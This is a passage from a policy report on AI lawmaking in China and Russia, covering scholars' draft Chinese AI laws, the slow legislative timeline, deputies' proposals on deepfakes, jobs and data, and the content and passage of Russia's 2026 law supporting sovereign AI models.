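In May the State Council listed the traffic bill for submission, with the police ministry as drafter, and by late August the Standing Committee was reviewing it. The AI law, by contrast, has no published drafter. If the State Council submitted a bill in the spring of 2027 and the Standing Committee took the usual time of about ten months, the law would pass in early 2028, around the end of the current NPC's term.

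Party leaders could shorten this timeline. The Standing Committee's 2026 plan leaves room for unscheduled bills that carry out Party decisions, including decisions on national security and on "new quality productive forces", the leadership's phrase for growth based on advanced technology. An AI bill would fit under either heading. A serious accident, or a political decision to have a law ready for an international event, could therefore prompt one with little public notice.

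### What scholars would put in the law

There is no official text yet, so Chinese academics have written their own drafts. These have no legal force, but some of the academics advise the government on AI legislation, so the drafts give a fair idea of the choices officials are considering.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published the first version of its model law in August 2023. Its main tool is a "negative list" of AI activities that need a permit. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that version 2.0, from April 2024, combines this list with record filing. A company would need a permit before starting a project on the list, but could go ahead with any other project after filing its details.

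Permits would cover some development work as well as finished services, according to a summary of a DigiChina forum on the first version. A laboratory could therefore need permission before it had any public users, which the 2023 generative AI rules do not require. Whether the permit requirement would cover frontier AI depends on who writes the list and how often they update it. A list based on uses, such as medicine or policing, could miss a general-purpose model that is dangerous because of what it can do.

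The CASS draft also requires human control of AI, which is directly relevant to the risk of losing control of it. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, would have to publish social responsibility reports. Outsiders could learn something about a company's precautions from such a report, but the company writes it, so it is a poor substitute for an independent test.

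In March 2024 a second group published a draft with a different emphasis. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang and Yang) sets out situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for misuse of AI. Its most important exemption would let developers train models on copyrighted works in most cases. The draft also protects content that people make with AI's help. Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University told Global Times that it also includes policy incentives for insurers to cover AI risks. Insurance could work well for frequent and measurable harms such as faulty medical software. It would do much less about loss of control, because insurers have no claims history for it and could not afford to cover the worst cases.

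For the most capable systems, the 2024 draft relies on extra supervision of "critical AI", a category that AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) highlights in its summary. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* contrasts this risk-based approach with the CASS model of a dedicated regulator and licences. Both drafts would give regulators a reason to examine powerful models before an accident, but under the CASS model a regulator could refuse permission for a project, a stronger power than supervising one already under way.

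Four research bodies linked to Zhejiang University released the newest draft in October 2026. Caixin's report on the Zhejiang draft (2026) introduces the draft with three practical problems: whether a company may train a model on an illustrator's work without permission, how far a provider is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, and how the victim of a face-swapped video can collect evidence. Scholars whom Caixin interviewed said the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. This suggests a move away from the broad permit system CASS proposed in 2023, but different teams with different interests wrote the three drafts, so they do not establish a trend.

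The Supreme People's Court provisionally answered some of the liability questions on 7 September 2026, when it issued 24 articles on AI disputes. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) explains that a claimant must normally show that a developer or provider was at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. Product liability applies only to AI in a physical form, such as a robot or a self-driving car. A developer that denies infringing someone's rights must disclose where its training data came from and how it trained the model. The articles help people who have already suffered harm, but they give no agency the power to inspect a model or stop its release.

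Courts also face limits that a statute could remove. The lawyer Zeng Lin told Procuratorate Daily (2026), the newspaper of China's prosecutors, that judges can use the 2023 generative AI measures to decide what care a company should have taken. They cannot decide a copyright claim directly under those measures, because the measures are a departmental rule and rank too low, and the Copyright Law has no article on training AI.

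Two academics told Legal Daily (2026) what they think the official law should contain. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at CASS, wants legislation over the next three to five years to let data flow more freely, divide liability between developers, providers and users, and support China's role in global AI governance. Zhi would also move algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law. Loss of control is not one of these priorities, although a statutory safety assessment could later include it. Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, thinks the law should mainly settle which body decides what and by which procedure. Such a law would be closer to Russia's framework law than to a detailed code, and agencies would again write most of the safety rules.

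### Why it is taking so long

Three years is an ordinary wait for a law on a difficult new subject, since about one Chinese law in eight in Truex's data took more than ten years. But slow lawmaking doesn't explain why the State Council took the AI law off its list in 2025 or why the 2026 promises were so careful.

The best-supported explanation is that officials prefer rules they can revise quickly, as they say openly. When vice minister Wu Zeng promised comprehensive AI legislation at a press conference, Wu also praised "small, fast and flexible" lawmaking. By Wu's figures, the State Council sent 60 bills to the Standing Committee in the five years to 2025, and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times. Zhi described the same strategy to Legal Daily, saying that rules for particular fields come first and a unified law follows "when conditions are ripe". Zhi considers conditions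 ripe when lawmakers understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules are working. Nobody has said how to tell when they understand enough, so these conditions could justify a very long wait.

Several experts who spoke to Procuratorate Daily defended gradual lawmaking with the "Collingridge dilemma". Governments can control a technology fairly easily while it is new but can't yet foresee its harms, and once the harms are clear, control has become difficult. The newspaper reports an early consensus among scholars that China should not attempt one comprehensive law right away, but should also stop waiting for trouble before it writes rules. Gradual lawmaking is reasonable for chatbots or recommendation systems, where regulators can learn from small failures. It is less suited to loss of control over AI, where the first serious failure might be irreversible.

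Local experiments are part of the same strategy. In October 2026, *Outlook* (2026), a magazine published by Xinhua, described local AI laws as scouting the way for national safety rules. Hangzhou and Xiamen had both published drafts for comment in July. China has worked this way before. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how self-driving cars and financial AI moved from local pilots towards national standards. But the titles of both city drafts are about promoting the AI industry, so legislators may learn more from them about subsidies and data access than about dangerous capabilities. Cities also cannot pilot a law on losing control of a frontier model the way they can test driverless taxis on a few closed streets.

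There is also good evidence that officials worry about burdening industry. Both 2026 plans include the phrase "healthy development" in the project's name, making growth part of its stated purpose. Zhi told Legal Daily that the law should emphasise encouraging innovation, with supervised trials and tolerance for honest mistakes. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *AI Legislation: EU Experience and China's Path*, warn against stretching the idea of security until it harms innovation. Yet ministries kept adding duties while the AI law was pending, including the labelling rules and the ban on virtual partners for children, so the worry seems to apply mainly to a broad law with obligations for every developer. The complaints behind the Zhejiang draft suggest that a single law could also reduce the burden on industry if it replaced overlapping procedures. Concern for industry therefore bears on what the law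 should contain at least as much as on whether to have one.

A related objection comes from a June 2026 essay in *Twenty-First Century*, a journal of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, which warns that "risk anxiety", including fear of AI dominating people, can lead governments to treat all AI as equally dangerous. The essay splits *zhineng*, the Chinese word for intelligence, into *neng* (capability) and *zhi* (roughly, judgement), and traces many risks to a mismatch between the two. On this view, legislators should match the rules to what a system can do and where people use it. This is a sound objection to strict rules for every chatbot, but a much weaker one to special duties for a few frontier developers, because those duties are meant for models with great capability and poor judgement.

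Rivalry between agencies is a plausible reason for the lack of a general AI law, but the evidence for it is indirect. Such a law would probably have to name a lead regulator, and several agencies could claim the role. The CAC leads on most existing rules, the industry ministry led on ethics review, and the NDRC has lately been speaking for the AI law in public. Xu and Zhang list the lack of a clear regulator among five problems facing Chinese AI legislation. Wang Yi (2026), a legal scholar at CASS, argues that scattered rules leave some activities unregulated and regulate others twice. The CASS drafters proposed a National AI Office to address the problem.

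All this shows that the agencies have something to fight over, but not that they are fighting or that a fight has delayed the bill. The State Council named a drafting body for each of the 14 bills it planned to submit, but none for the AI law. This could mean that agencies disagree about who should lead, or equally that it is too early in the work for anyone to have been chosen.

Academics disagree too, though this probably matters less, because the Party has passed laws over scholars' objections before. In *The AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility*, a discussion by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), the editors wrote that most scholars wanted faster AI legislation but still argued over its aims, structure and specific rules. Chang Tsi & Partners saw no consensus by December 2026 even on whether China needs an AI statute. Such disagreement gives officials a respectable reason to wait.

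The last explanation is that China is watching what happens to foreign laws. Chinese scholars do study them. Wang Yi, for example, notes criticism that the EU's strict risk categories raise barriers to small firms and that the looser American approach invites misuse of data and discrimination by algorithms. In an April 2026 interview with the Hong Kong news site 香港01, *與AI共存．二｜當AI越來越強大* ("Coexisting with AI, Part 2"), the legal scholar Deng Dewen argues that Chinese lawmakers have deliberately given themselves time to observe. Deng cites the word "interim" in the title of the generative AI measures and the AI law's place among the preparatory projects. Both facts are consistent with this explanation, but also with all the others.

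Officials have said little on this point. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, came closest in March 2026, when he told 环球时报 (2026), the Chinese edition of Global Times, that AI legislation was a problem for the whole world and needed to balance regulation and protection. The timing offers some support for foreign influence, since the State Council dropped the law from its list in 2025, the same year that Washington cancelled its requirement for developers to share safety test results and European leaders promised simpler rules. But Singer and Sheehan's account of Chinese policy would also explain the lack of a law without any foreign influence. In their account, control loosens and tightens with the leadership's view of China's own economic and technological position.

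## What do Chinese deputies and political advisers say about AI risk?

Chinese deputies and political advisers talk mostly about harms that people have already experienced: cloned voices, students using chatbots to do their homework, lost jobs, leaked data and copied books. A few have raised national security. Very few of their public statements deal with loss of control over AI, although China's premier has warned about it.

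### Bills, suggestions and proposals

Deputies can submit bills, which seek action by the legislature, or suggestions, which usually go to a ministry. A delegation can also sponsor a bill. CPPCC members can submit neither, but they can make proposals. English-language news reports often call all three "proposals", so it isn't always clear which kind a speaker submitted.

Deputies submit far more suggestions than bills. They made 9,160 suggestions in March 2025, which officials sent to 211 organisations. China Daily's *Lawmakers' thousands of proposals receive responses* (2025) repeats the official claim that all had been "fully addressed" by November. "Fully addressed" means that each deputy got an answer, though the answer may have been a refusal.

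Deputies' bills take longer. In about 45 years, only one has reached the agenda of the session at which deputies submitted it, a 1993 bill on preparing for Hong Kong's handover. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) explains that this is partly because officials fix the agenda in advance. The committee that handles a bill reports on it late in the year. The NPC does not publish the bills, so the committee's short summary is often the best public record of what deputies wanted.

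### One AI bill and its answer

In March 2023, thirty deputies led by Fang Lan of the Shaanxi delegation submitted a bill calling for an AI law. They argued that despite the government's efforts, serious problems remained, including safety, ethics and leaks of private information. The NPC education and science committee's report lists the bill's four requests: to protect basic human rights and values, regulate ethical conduct, set up a system of supervision and review, and strengthen international cooperation and standards.

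The committee discussed the bill on 17 November, and the Standing Committee approved its report on 29 December. Most of the committee's reply describes work already under way, including the generative AI measures, the State Council's 2023 plan and local AI laws in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Government agencies had also discussed privacy and liability for harm. The committee promised to study the main issues and urge the agencies to consider the deputies' ideas and work faster. It hoped that an AI law could enter an annual legislative plan "when conditions are ripe".

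Fang's group learned after nine months that the executive was already working on the subject. The committee took no position on any of the four requests. AI entered the Standing Committee's plan in 2024 as a backup project, but the State Council's own work is enough to explain its inclusion.

Deputies tried again in each of the next two years.

| Year | Bills of all kinds | Who led the call for an AI law | Main requests | Committee's answer |
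|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 271 | Fang Lan, Shaanxi delegation | Rights, ethics, supervision, international standards | Will study the issues and urge agencies on |
| 2024 | 298 | Fang Yan, lawyer | Protection of state secrets, prevention of AI-driven espionage | The science ministry has a "framework draft" |
| 2025 | 269 | Quan Heng, Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences | Risk tiers, social impact assessments, clear liability | No meaningful update |

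In its most informative answer, from 2024, the committee named the Ministry of Science and Technology as the lead drafter of the AI law (Changhao, 2025, *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2024 Legislative Proposals*). The framework draft is not public, and it is unclear whether the ministry still leads the work.

Quan's proposal is the most detailed of the three. According to Geopolitechs (2025), it would sort AI into prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks and low-risk systems, which are essentially the categories of the EU's AI Act. The proposal also asks for more research funding and some tolerance of honest mistakes. Others want a similar approach, including Zhou Yunjie, the chairman of the appliance maker Haier, who asked for AI standards and a risk-based management system in March 2026 (GMT8 Press, *Zhou Yunjie*, 2026).

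At least one of the 268 legislative bills of 2025 proposed an AI law, but the total number concerning AI is hard to establish. *The Case of Dwindling NPC Delegate Bills* (Changhao, 2025) groups the bills into 145 legislative projects without giving a total for AI. A count based on titles would probably be too low, since a bill to amend the Copyright Law or the Criminal Law can be about AI without mentioning it in the title. On a related subject, the Yunnan delegation wanted a law on cross-border data flows with special protection for children's data. The National Data Administration answered that it preferred to carry out existing policy, which Changhao reads as a polite rejection.

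Deputies submitted 226 bills in March 2026, the fewest in at least two decades (Changhao 2026, *2025 Recording & Review Report*). The committees' reports on each year's bills normally come out by the end of December.

### What they ask for

The most concrete requests concern deepfakes and fraud, partly because some of the speakers are victims. In March 2025 Lei Jun, an NPC deputy and the founder of the electronics and car company Xiaomi, filed a suggestion asking for a separate law on AI face-swapping and voice cloning, more self-discipline in the industry and better public awareness. Imitations of his voice had spread online the previous October. Jin Dong, an actor and CPPCC member, wanted industry rules after swindlers used AI-generated images of him to defraud his fans, as Newsgd's *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"* (2025) reports.

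Zhong Zheng, a deputy and vice-president of the appliance maker Midea, was worried about fake videos of celebrities and experts being used to cheat elderly people. She asked the legislature to amend the Copyright Law and other laws to settle who is liable, according to *Guardrails needed for AI growth* (Cao, 2025). Lei and Zhong both help to run companies that use AI in their products, and Shine's *The slippery slope* reports similar warnings from executives in cybersecurity and AI services. Their concern may well be sincere, but a rule against cloned faces would also put little burden on most of these companies, because it would apply mainly to the makers and users of cloning tools.

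The warnings about young people are mostly about education. Gou Xinglong, a deputy and vice-president of Sichuan University of Arts and Science, said in March 2026 that college students increasingly misuse AI. Other deputies were concerned about ghostwritten homework and addiction to AI chat, according to *Beware of AI's adverse effects on students, lawmakers warn* (Chen, 2026). Xu Kun, a CPPCC member who heads Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, warned of "intellectual laziness" in Xinhua's *CPPCC member warns against 'intellectual laziness' as AI reshapes education* (2026). They wanted schools, parents and government to guide students better. A month later, regulators went much further and banned virtual partners for minors.

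Ma Yide, a deputy and law dean at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the most ambitious proposal on jobs, also in March 2026. Ma wants companies to assess the effect on employment before replacing workers with AI on a large scale, much as builders assess environmental effects. If a project destroys more jobs than it creates, the company would have to pay for retraining and job placement. Ma would also add "technology-driven unemployment" to the unemployment insurance rules, with longer benefits and a living allowance during training. Companies that gain from AI might pay into a fund to help cover the cost.

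China Policy's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* (2026) also reports a proposal from Yao Jinbo, a deputy and chief executive of 58.com, an online classifieds company that carries job listings. Yao wants an employment monitoring system that involves recruitment platforms, so his company could gain a role in it.

Deputies and advisers have asked for both more protection of data and more sharing of it. Wu Yiqin, a CPPCC member and deputy head of the China Writers Association, called in 2025 for copyright standards for AI. Miao Wei, a deputy and senior vice-president of the telecoms company ZTE, wants stronger protection for facial data and an open platform with computing power for training large models, according to GMT8 Press' *Clarify legal boundaries, strengthen personal data protection in the AI era* (2026). In medicine, the CPPCC member Zhu Tongyu, of Fudan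 University, wants hospitals to share more data under clear rules. The deputy Geng Funeng, who chairs a pharmaceutical company, would limit what AI may do in clinics and make doctors fully responsible for patients' safety, according to Yicai Global's *Delegates Urge Stronger Oversight of AI in Healthcare at Two Sessions*.

National security concerns about AI include attacks on AI systems and dependence on foreign ones. Zhang Yi, a CPPCC member and partner at the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, warned in 2025 that hacked AI systems could endanger public order and national security, and also wanted legislation to "counter foreign containment". In 2024, Zhang Yunquan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences called for a state-led effort to build a "sovereign LLM", meaning a domestic large language model, according to South China Morning Post's *China's lawmakers call for more AI development to catch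 up with US* (2024).

Commercial interests are easiest to see in cybersecurity. In March 2026, Zhou Hongyi, a CPPCC member and the founder of 360 Security Group, proposed a plan for the AI industry that emphasizes AI-powered security products (China Daily, *Framework for AI expansion mooted*, 2026). Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the rival company Qi An Xin, warned at the same meetings that AI agents increase security risks and that the future risks of robots are "undoubtedly very serious". Both men may be right about the dangers they describe, but their companies sell protection against them.

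### Calls for restraint

Many deputies and advisers also want the state to be lenient with AI companies. Nick Chan Hiu-fung, a Hong Kong lawyer and NPC deputy, said in March 2026 that some court cases indicated that AI development "should not be overly restricted", because generative AI naturally has gaps while it is developing. *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (Cao and Jiang, 2026) quotes him as also wanting suitable laws, and perhaps a consolidation of the cases, so that courts reach consistent results.

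Others made a similar argument in March 2025, when the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek dominated the meetings. South China Morning Post (2025) reported that CPPCC members including Zhou Hongyi cautioned against overregulating AI companies. Lü Hongbing, a lawyer and CPPCC member, thought a statute would take too long and preferred administrative regulations on the matters that most concern the public, according to Global Times. Li Jinghong, a CPPCC member and Tsinghua University professor, planned to propose an AI promotion law covering training, employment, copyright and international cooperation. So Chinese politicians who call for an AI law may want one that mainly helps the industry.

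Zhang Yi, the lawyer who warned about hacked systems, holds both positions. People's Daily Online reported that by January 2026 he had submitted AI proposals three years in a row, and that he wanted a dedicated law because the current rules are scattered. He also praised existing policy for leaving "room for trial and error", and in 2025 he had recommended supervised trials and agency guidance for urgent problems.

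### What the Standing Committee hears and what Party leaders say

The Standing Committee regularly invites experts to lecture its members. The computer scientists Tan Tieniu and Sun Ninghui have both spoken to it about AI. Tan lectured on AI and its social effects in October 2018, and Sun on AI and "intelligent computing" in April 2024. Much of Sun's lecture was about computing power and China's technological choices. On safety, he discussed faked videos, fraud with cloned voices, and models that generate false information or reproduce Western political views. He urged China to speed up its AI law. Deputies raise much the same risks in public.

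Party leaders have spoken more directly about losing control of AI. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee asked for a regulatory system for AI safety. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for risk warnings and an emergency response system.

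Premier Li Qiang gave the strongest warning in June 2026, at the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian. He said that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). The exact wording is uncertain because the source is an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor. Li also mentioned lost jobs and security threats.

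The draft five-year plan that deputies reviewed in March 2026 calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, including safety monitoring and emergency response, as The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* reports. No earlier five-year plan mentioned AI safety, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

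Like the leaders, deputies call AI a "double-edged sword" and ask for "healthy development" or a balance between development and security. But they seldom repeat the leaders' phrases about human control.

### Do deputies raise new concerns?

Chinese deputies and political advisers mostly repeat official concerns and make them more specific. The Party asked for better employment impact assessments in October 2025, and the labour ministry promised documents on AI and jobs in January 2026, before Ma Yide spoke about the issue in March. Regulators had published draft rules on AI companions three months before deputies warned about addiction to AI chat. The deep synthesis rules had been in force for two years when Lei Jun asked for a law on cloned faces and voices.

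The details of a proposal can still be new. Ma asked companies to pay into a fund for workers displaced by AI, which the Party had not done. Deputies' bills on other subjects have changed the legislative agenda. A 2021 bill on protecting China's fertile black soil led an NPC committee to draft a law that year. No AI bill has yet had a comparable effect.

The NPC's procedures encourage deputies to agree with official priorities. Since 2020 the Standing Committee has arranged for ministries and courts to brief deputies and recommend topics before deputies submit anything. It also wants submissions to meet political and quality standards, and each delegation helps check that they do. Changhao thinks this is why the number of bills has fallen, while the number of suggestions, which are harder to monitor, has kept rising. In an interview with Table.Media, he also said that open dissent in NPC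 votes has become rarer, partly because political loyalty now counts for more in the selection of deputies.

### Why so little about loss of control?

None of the deputies and advisers quoted above asked for rules to keep a highly capable AI system under human control. Qi Xiangdong's warning about agents comes fairly close, but it concerns their security. The most relevant headline from the March 2026 meetings is China Daily's *Humans must retain control of AI's development* (2026), but the article is an interview with Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, whom the newspaper doesn't present as a deputy or adviser.

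Deputies have ordinary reasons to choose subjects other than loss of control of AI. Voters and colleagues know someone who has lost money to a cloned voice, and a ministry can answer a request about fraud with a concrete measure. Party leaders usually discuss loss of control as a matter for international governance, which is the work of diplomats and technical experts. Fear of breaking a taboo is an unlikely reason, because Xi and Li Qiang have both spoken publicly about keeping AI under control.

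The public record also doesn't show that deputies are unconcerned. The press covers only a small fraction of the thousands of suggestions made each year, and probably prefers famous speakers and familiar problems. A committee may summarize a bill in two or three sentences, and could easily reduce a clause on shutting down dangerous systems to the word "safety". Delegations may also filter out a proposal before submission, particularly if it doesn't match a ministry's current work.

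## What does Russia's 2026 AI law do, and how was it passed?

Russia's first general AI law is mainly about industrial support. It lets the government support large AI models that Russians own and control, and require their use in place of foreign models. Its few safety duties apply only to developers who want that support. A March 2026 draft would have regulated AI much more strictly, but the government removed most of the safety duties before the bill reached the State Duma.

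On 26 July 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed Federal Law No. 243-FZ, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Russian Federation", which was bill No. 1271570-8 in the Duma. The law has only 13 articles.

### Which models does it cover?

The law applies to large foundation models. The Moscow City News Agency (2026) reproduces the definition nearly in full. A program must meet all of these conditions:

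- It performs intellectual tasks about as well as people do, or better.
- It learns from data in order to find patterns, provide information, make decisions or predict outcomes, for goals that a person sets.
- It serves as a basis for creating and improving other software.
- It has at least one billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training.
- People use it for a large number of different tasks.

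Only the parameter count is easy to check. The definition includes no test for human-level work and doesn't specify how many tasks count as "a large number".

A billion parameters is a low threshold. Models of that size can run on a phone, and Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that businesses already use models with three billion or more. The law therefore covers ordinary commercial chatbots, including foreign ones. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as examples, alongside the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat. The law does not cover narrower tools, including the recommendation systems that China has regulated since 2022.

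### Sovereign and national models

From 1 March 2027, a developer can seek one of two statuses for a large foundation model. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the basic conditions, which are the same for both.

The developer must be a company under Russian control, meaning that the Russian state, a region, a municipality or Russian citizens with no other citizenship hold more than 50% of the votes. A foreign partner can therefore own a minority share. The developer must process users' requests and store data in data centres in Russia owned by Russian companies. The model also needs official confirmation that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

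A *sovereign* model must also be Russian at every stage of development, and its developer must be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A *national* model can use open-source foreign components, including complete models such as Qwen or DeepSeek, but the Russian developer must still determine the model's "essential characteristics", which the government will list.

Technical standards contain nothing close to the values condition. A 2022 presidential decree lists traditional values such as patriotism, strong families and historical memory, but it is hard to say how a chatbot would fail on any of these. The requirement to comply with Russian law is more concrete and probably matters more. Since 2022 it has been a crime in Russia to spread "false information" about the armed forces, so a model that describes the war in Ukraine as foreign newspapers do could have trouble gaining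 either status. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko, who oversees digital policy, said the criteria were meant to distinguish Russian AI so that the state could support it and encourage its use in critical fields, according to Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

### What developers get, and what they owe

Developers of sovereign and national models can receive money, property, guarantees and information from the state. They can also train their models on data from government information systems. The law doesn't set any amounts for this support.

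Article 10 gives these developers an exception to copyright. They may train a model on a protected work if they obtained a copy lawfully, or if the work is publicly available and no technical barrier prevents its analysis. For example, a developer can use an illustrator's open website but cannot bypass a newspaper's paywall. Developers need no consent and pay nothing. According to Klerk (2026), a Russian site for accountants and businesses, authors also cannot demand the removal of their works. Data protection law still applies to personal information in these works.

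In return, developers of these models must take "organisational and technical measures" to keep them secure, write operating rules and maintain technical documentation.

A company in Novosibirsk that retrains an open Chinese model for customer service, for example, would count as a developer, because the law defines development to include modification. If the company never applies for a status, it has almost no duties. It must tell its users who owns the rights to the output and on what terms they can use and save it, and let them label audio and video. To get national status, it must meet the ownership, data centre and values conditions and accept the three developer duties. It then gets the copyright exception and access to state data.

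The government can specify cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed, though in finance it needs the central bank's agreement. The bill's explanatory note mentions state information systems, but the law doesn't limit this power to those systems. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the eventual list could be broader, which would force more organisations to give up foreign models. In all other cases, the law doesn't stop Russians from using foreign models.

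The law came into force on 1 September 2026, but most provisions with practical effect start on 1 March 2027. These include the model statuses, the developers' duties, labelling and the government's power to require domestic models. Until 1 September 2032, the requirement to use domestic models will not apply to information systems with large foundation models that existed or were running on 1 March 2027, if they process and store their data in Russia. A ministry that installs a foreign model in February 2027 could therefore keep it for more than five years.

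### Is labelling compulsory?

Under Article 9 of Russia's 2026 AI law, labelling AI content is optional for users, but large platforms must make it possible. Two headlines about the law are therefore misleading. Before the vote, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* reported that labelling had been cancelled, and the Russian advertising site Sostav (2026) later ran the headline that deputies had passed a law on labelling AI content.

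Anyone who uses a large foundation model to make audio or visual material must be able to add a notice that AI was involved. The user and the AI service agree on the notice's form and position. A platform must offer its users the same option if people use it to create personal pages and share information, it carries content in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, it can show advertising aimed at consumers in Russia, and more than 500,000 users in Russia visit it each day.

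The platform doesn't have to detect AI content or check what users upload, and there is no fine for leaving off the label. The article doesn't cover AI-written text. It does little against fraud, since someone who clones a voice to steal money won't label the recording. It may help honest users, and the button would already exist if the rules became stricter. A bill submitted after the signing, No. 1317978-8, would make AI services responsible for labelling.

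### The stricter draft

The Ministry of Digital Development held a consultation on its first draft from 18 March to 15 April 2026. The draft covered almost the whole AI market, except defence and state security. It assigned duties to developers of models, operators of AI systems, owners of AI services and users. A company that connected another firm's model to its own software would have counted as an operator, according to the law firm KKMP.

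Operators would have had the most important safety duties. BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026) ("The AI Law in Russia") says they would have had to test whether people could use their systems for illegal purposes, record incidents, and suspend a system immediately if it threatened life, health, state security, property or the environment. Developers would have had to model the risks of a system's intended uses. Federal agencies could have ordered unscheduled inspections of operators and issued binding instructions.

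Stricter rules would have limited the state's own information systems and important infrastructure to "trusted" models from a special register. To qualify, a model had to process its data in Russia, meet quality requirements for the relevant industry, and satisfy security requirements set by the FSB, the domestic security service, and FSTEC, the agency for technical information protection. Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework* describes this combination of testing and certification as a move towards tighter state control.

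| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers, operators, service owners and users | Developers of sovereign and national models |
| Testing and risk assessment | Developers model risks; operators test for illegal uses | No specific tests |
| Dangerous faults | Operators suspend the system and record incidents | No such duty |
| Enforcement | Unscheduled inspections and binding instructions | No sanctions |
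| State systems | Only trusted models that meet FSB and FSTEC requirements | Government may require sovereign or national models |
| Labelling | Services label; platforms with over 100,000 daily users check, then label or delete | Users may label; platforms with over 500,000 daily users let them |
| Liability | Separate rules for each role | General law applies |
| People affected by AI decisions | Explanation and human review | No such right |
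| Copyright exception for training | Any developer | Developers of sovereign and national models |
| Planned start | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2026 and 1 March 2027 |

Some of the duties dropped from the law would have served the state more than the public. KKMP points out that an AI service with more than 500,000 daily users would have had to keep users' messages for six months and other user information for three years, and hand them to authorised state bodies.

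### Who objected, and what did the government remove?

Businesses objected mainly to the provisions on labelling, liability and copyright, according to 76.ru's *Мягкий, но обтекаемый* (2026) ("Soft but Vague"). They called compulsory labelling excessive and sometimes technically impossible. Irina Travina, president of the IT association SibAcademSoft, feared that the authorities could hold developers liable even if they had tried to block forbidden content. The draft excused companies that took precautions, but KKMP read it as requiring *exhaustive* measures, which would be very hard to prove for a chatbot that can answer almost any question.

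The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which advises the president on civil law, found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright. Denuo links this criticism to the removal of the draft's rules on liability and on copyright in works made with AI, as well as the trusted models and a ban on cross-border AI systems.

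These objections explain only some of the cuts. The government also dropped testing, incident records and the duty to suspend a dangerous system, which were not among the main complaints that 76.ru reports. Companies may have opposed them in private. These safety duties also depended on the scheme of developers, operators and service owners, which the government may have found simpler to drop entirely than to repair.

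By June the government had a 13-article draft that covered only large foundation models. www1.ru reported that the government had postponed the question of training on copyrighted works, but the bill that deputies considered in July contained the copyright exception. Either the government restored the exception at the last moment or the report was wrong.

### Two weeks in the Duma

The government introduced the bill on 25 June, and the Duma's governing council circulated it the same day. Deputies passed it at first reading on 7 July and at second and third readings on 8 July, 13 days after its introduction. The Federation Council approved it on 17 July. Putin signed it on Sunday, 26 July, along with 36 other laws, according to 76.ru's *Президент одновременно подписал 37 документов* (2026) ("The President Signed 37 Documents at Once").

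The business newspaper Kommersant (2026) compared the first-reading text with the final one and found that most of the changes were clarifications. Deputies replaced "innovation economy" with "digital economy" and changed the Russian term for a dataset. They also dropped a requirement that developers of sovereign models be able to reproduce the "matrix of initial coefficients", apparently the values a model starts with before training.

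The main change after the first reading was to extend the labelling rules from social networks to all large platforms that meet the conditions. In the copyright article, deputies replaced "or" with "and", so a work that a developer takes from the internet must be both public and open to analysis. They rejected deputy Mikhail Sheremet's proposal to give small and medium-sized companies a simpler route to national status.

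Ben Noble's research on earlier Dumas found that ministries often rewrite government bills while they are in parliament. With the AI law, the government did most of the rewriting before introducing the bill, during the ten weeks after the consultation closed. It removed the safety duties in that period, so the change would not have been apparent from the Duma's debates alone.

Those duties might still return. On 17 July the law firm Firm.One (2026) wrote that work was continuing on other federal AI laws, including the March draft. But Denuo treats that draft as the original version of the law that passed. If Firm.One is right, the government may have separated support for the industry from regulation and postponed regulation, the harder part.

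### What has the government decided since?

By early December 2026 the main implementing decrees were still drafts. According to Klerk, the law requires the government to issue at least seven acts. On 6 October Ivan Lebedev, a deputy minister of digital development, said six decrees were planned. The ministry published a package for public comment in late November and wants the main provisions to take effect on 1 March 2027.

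The package sets out how a model would gain sovereign or national status, as the technology news site CNews (2026) describes:

1. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences checks whether the model complies with the law and fits the "cultural context".
2. The developer applies to the ministry, which reviews the documents and asks the security agencies for approval.
3. A government commission on digital development decides, on the recommendation of its AI subcommittee.
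4. The ministry adds successful models to a public register.

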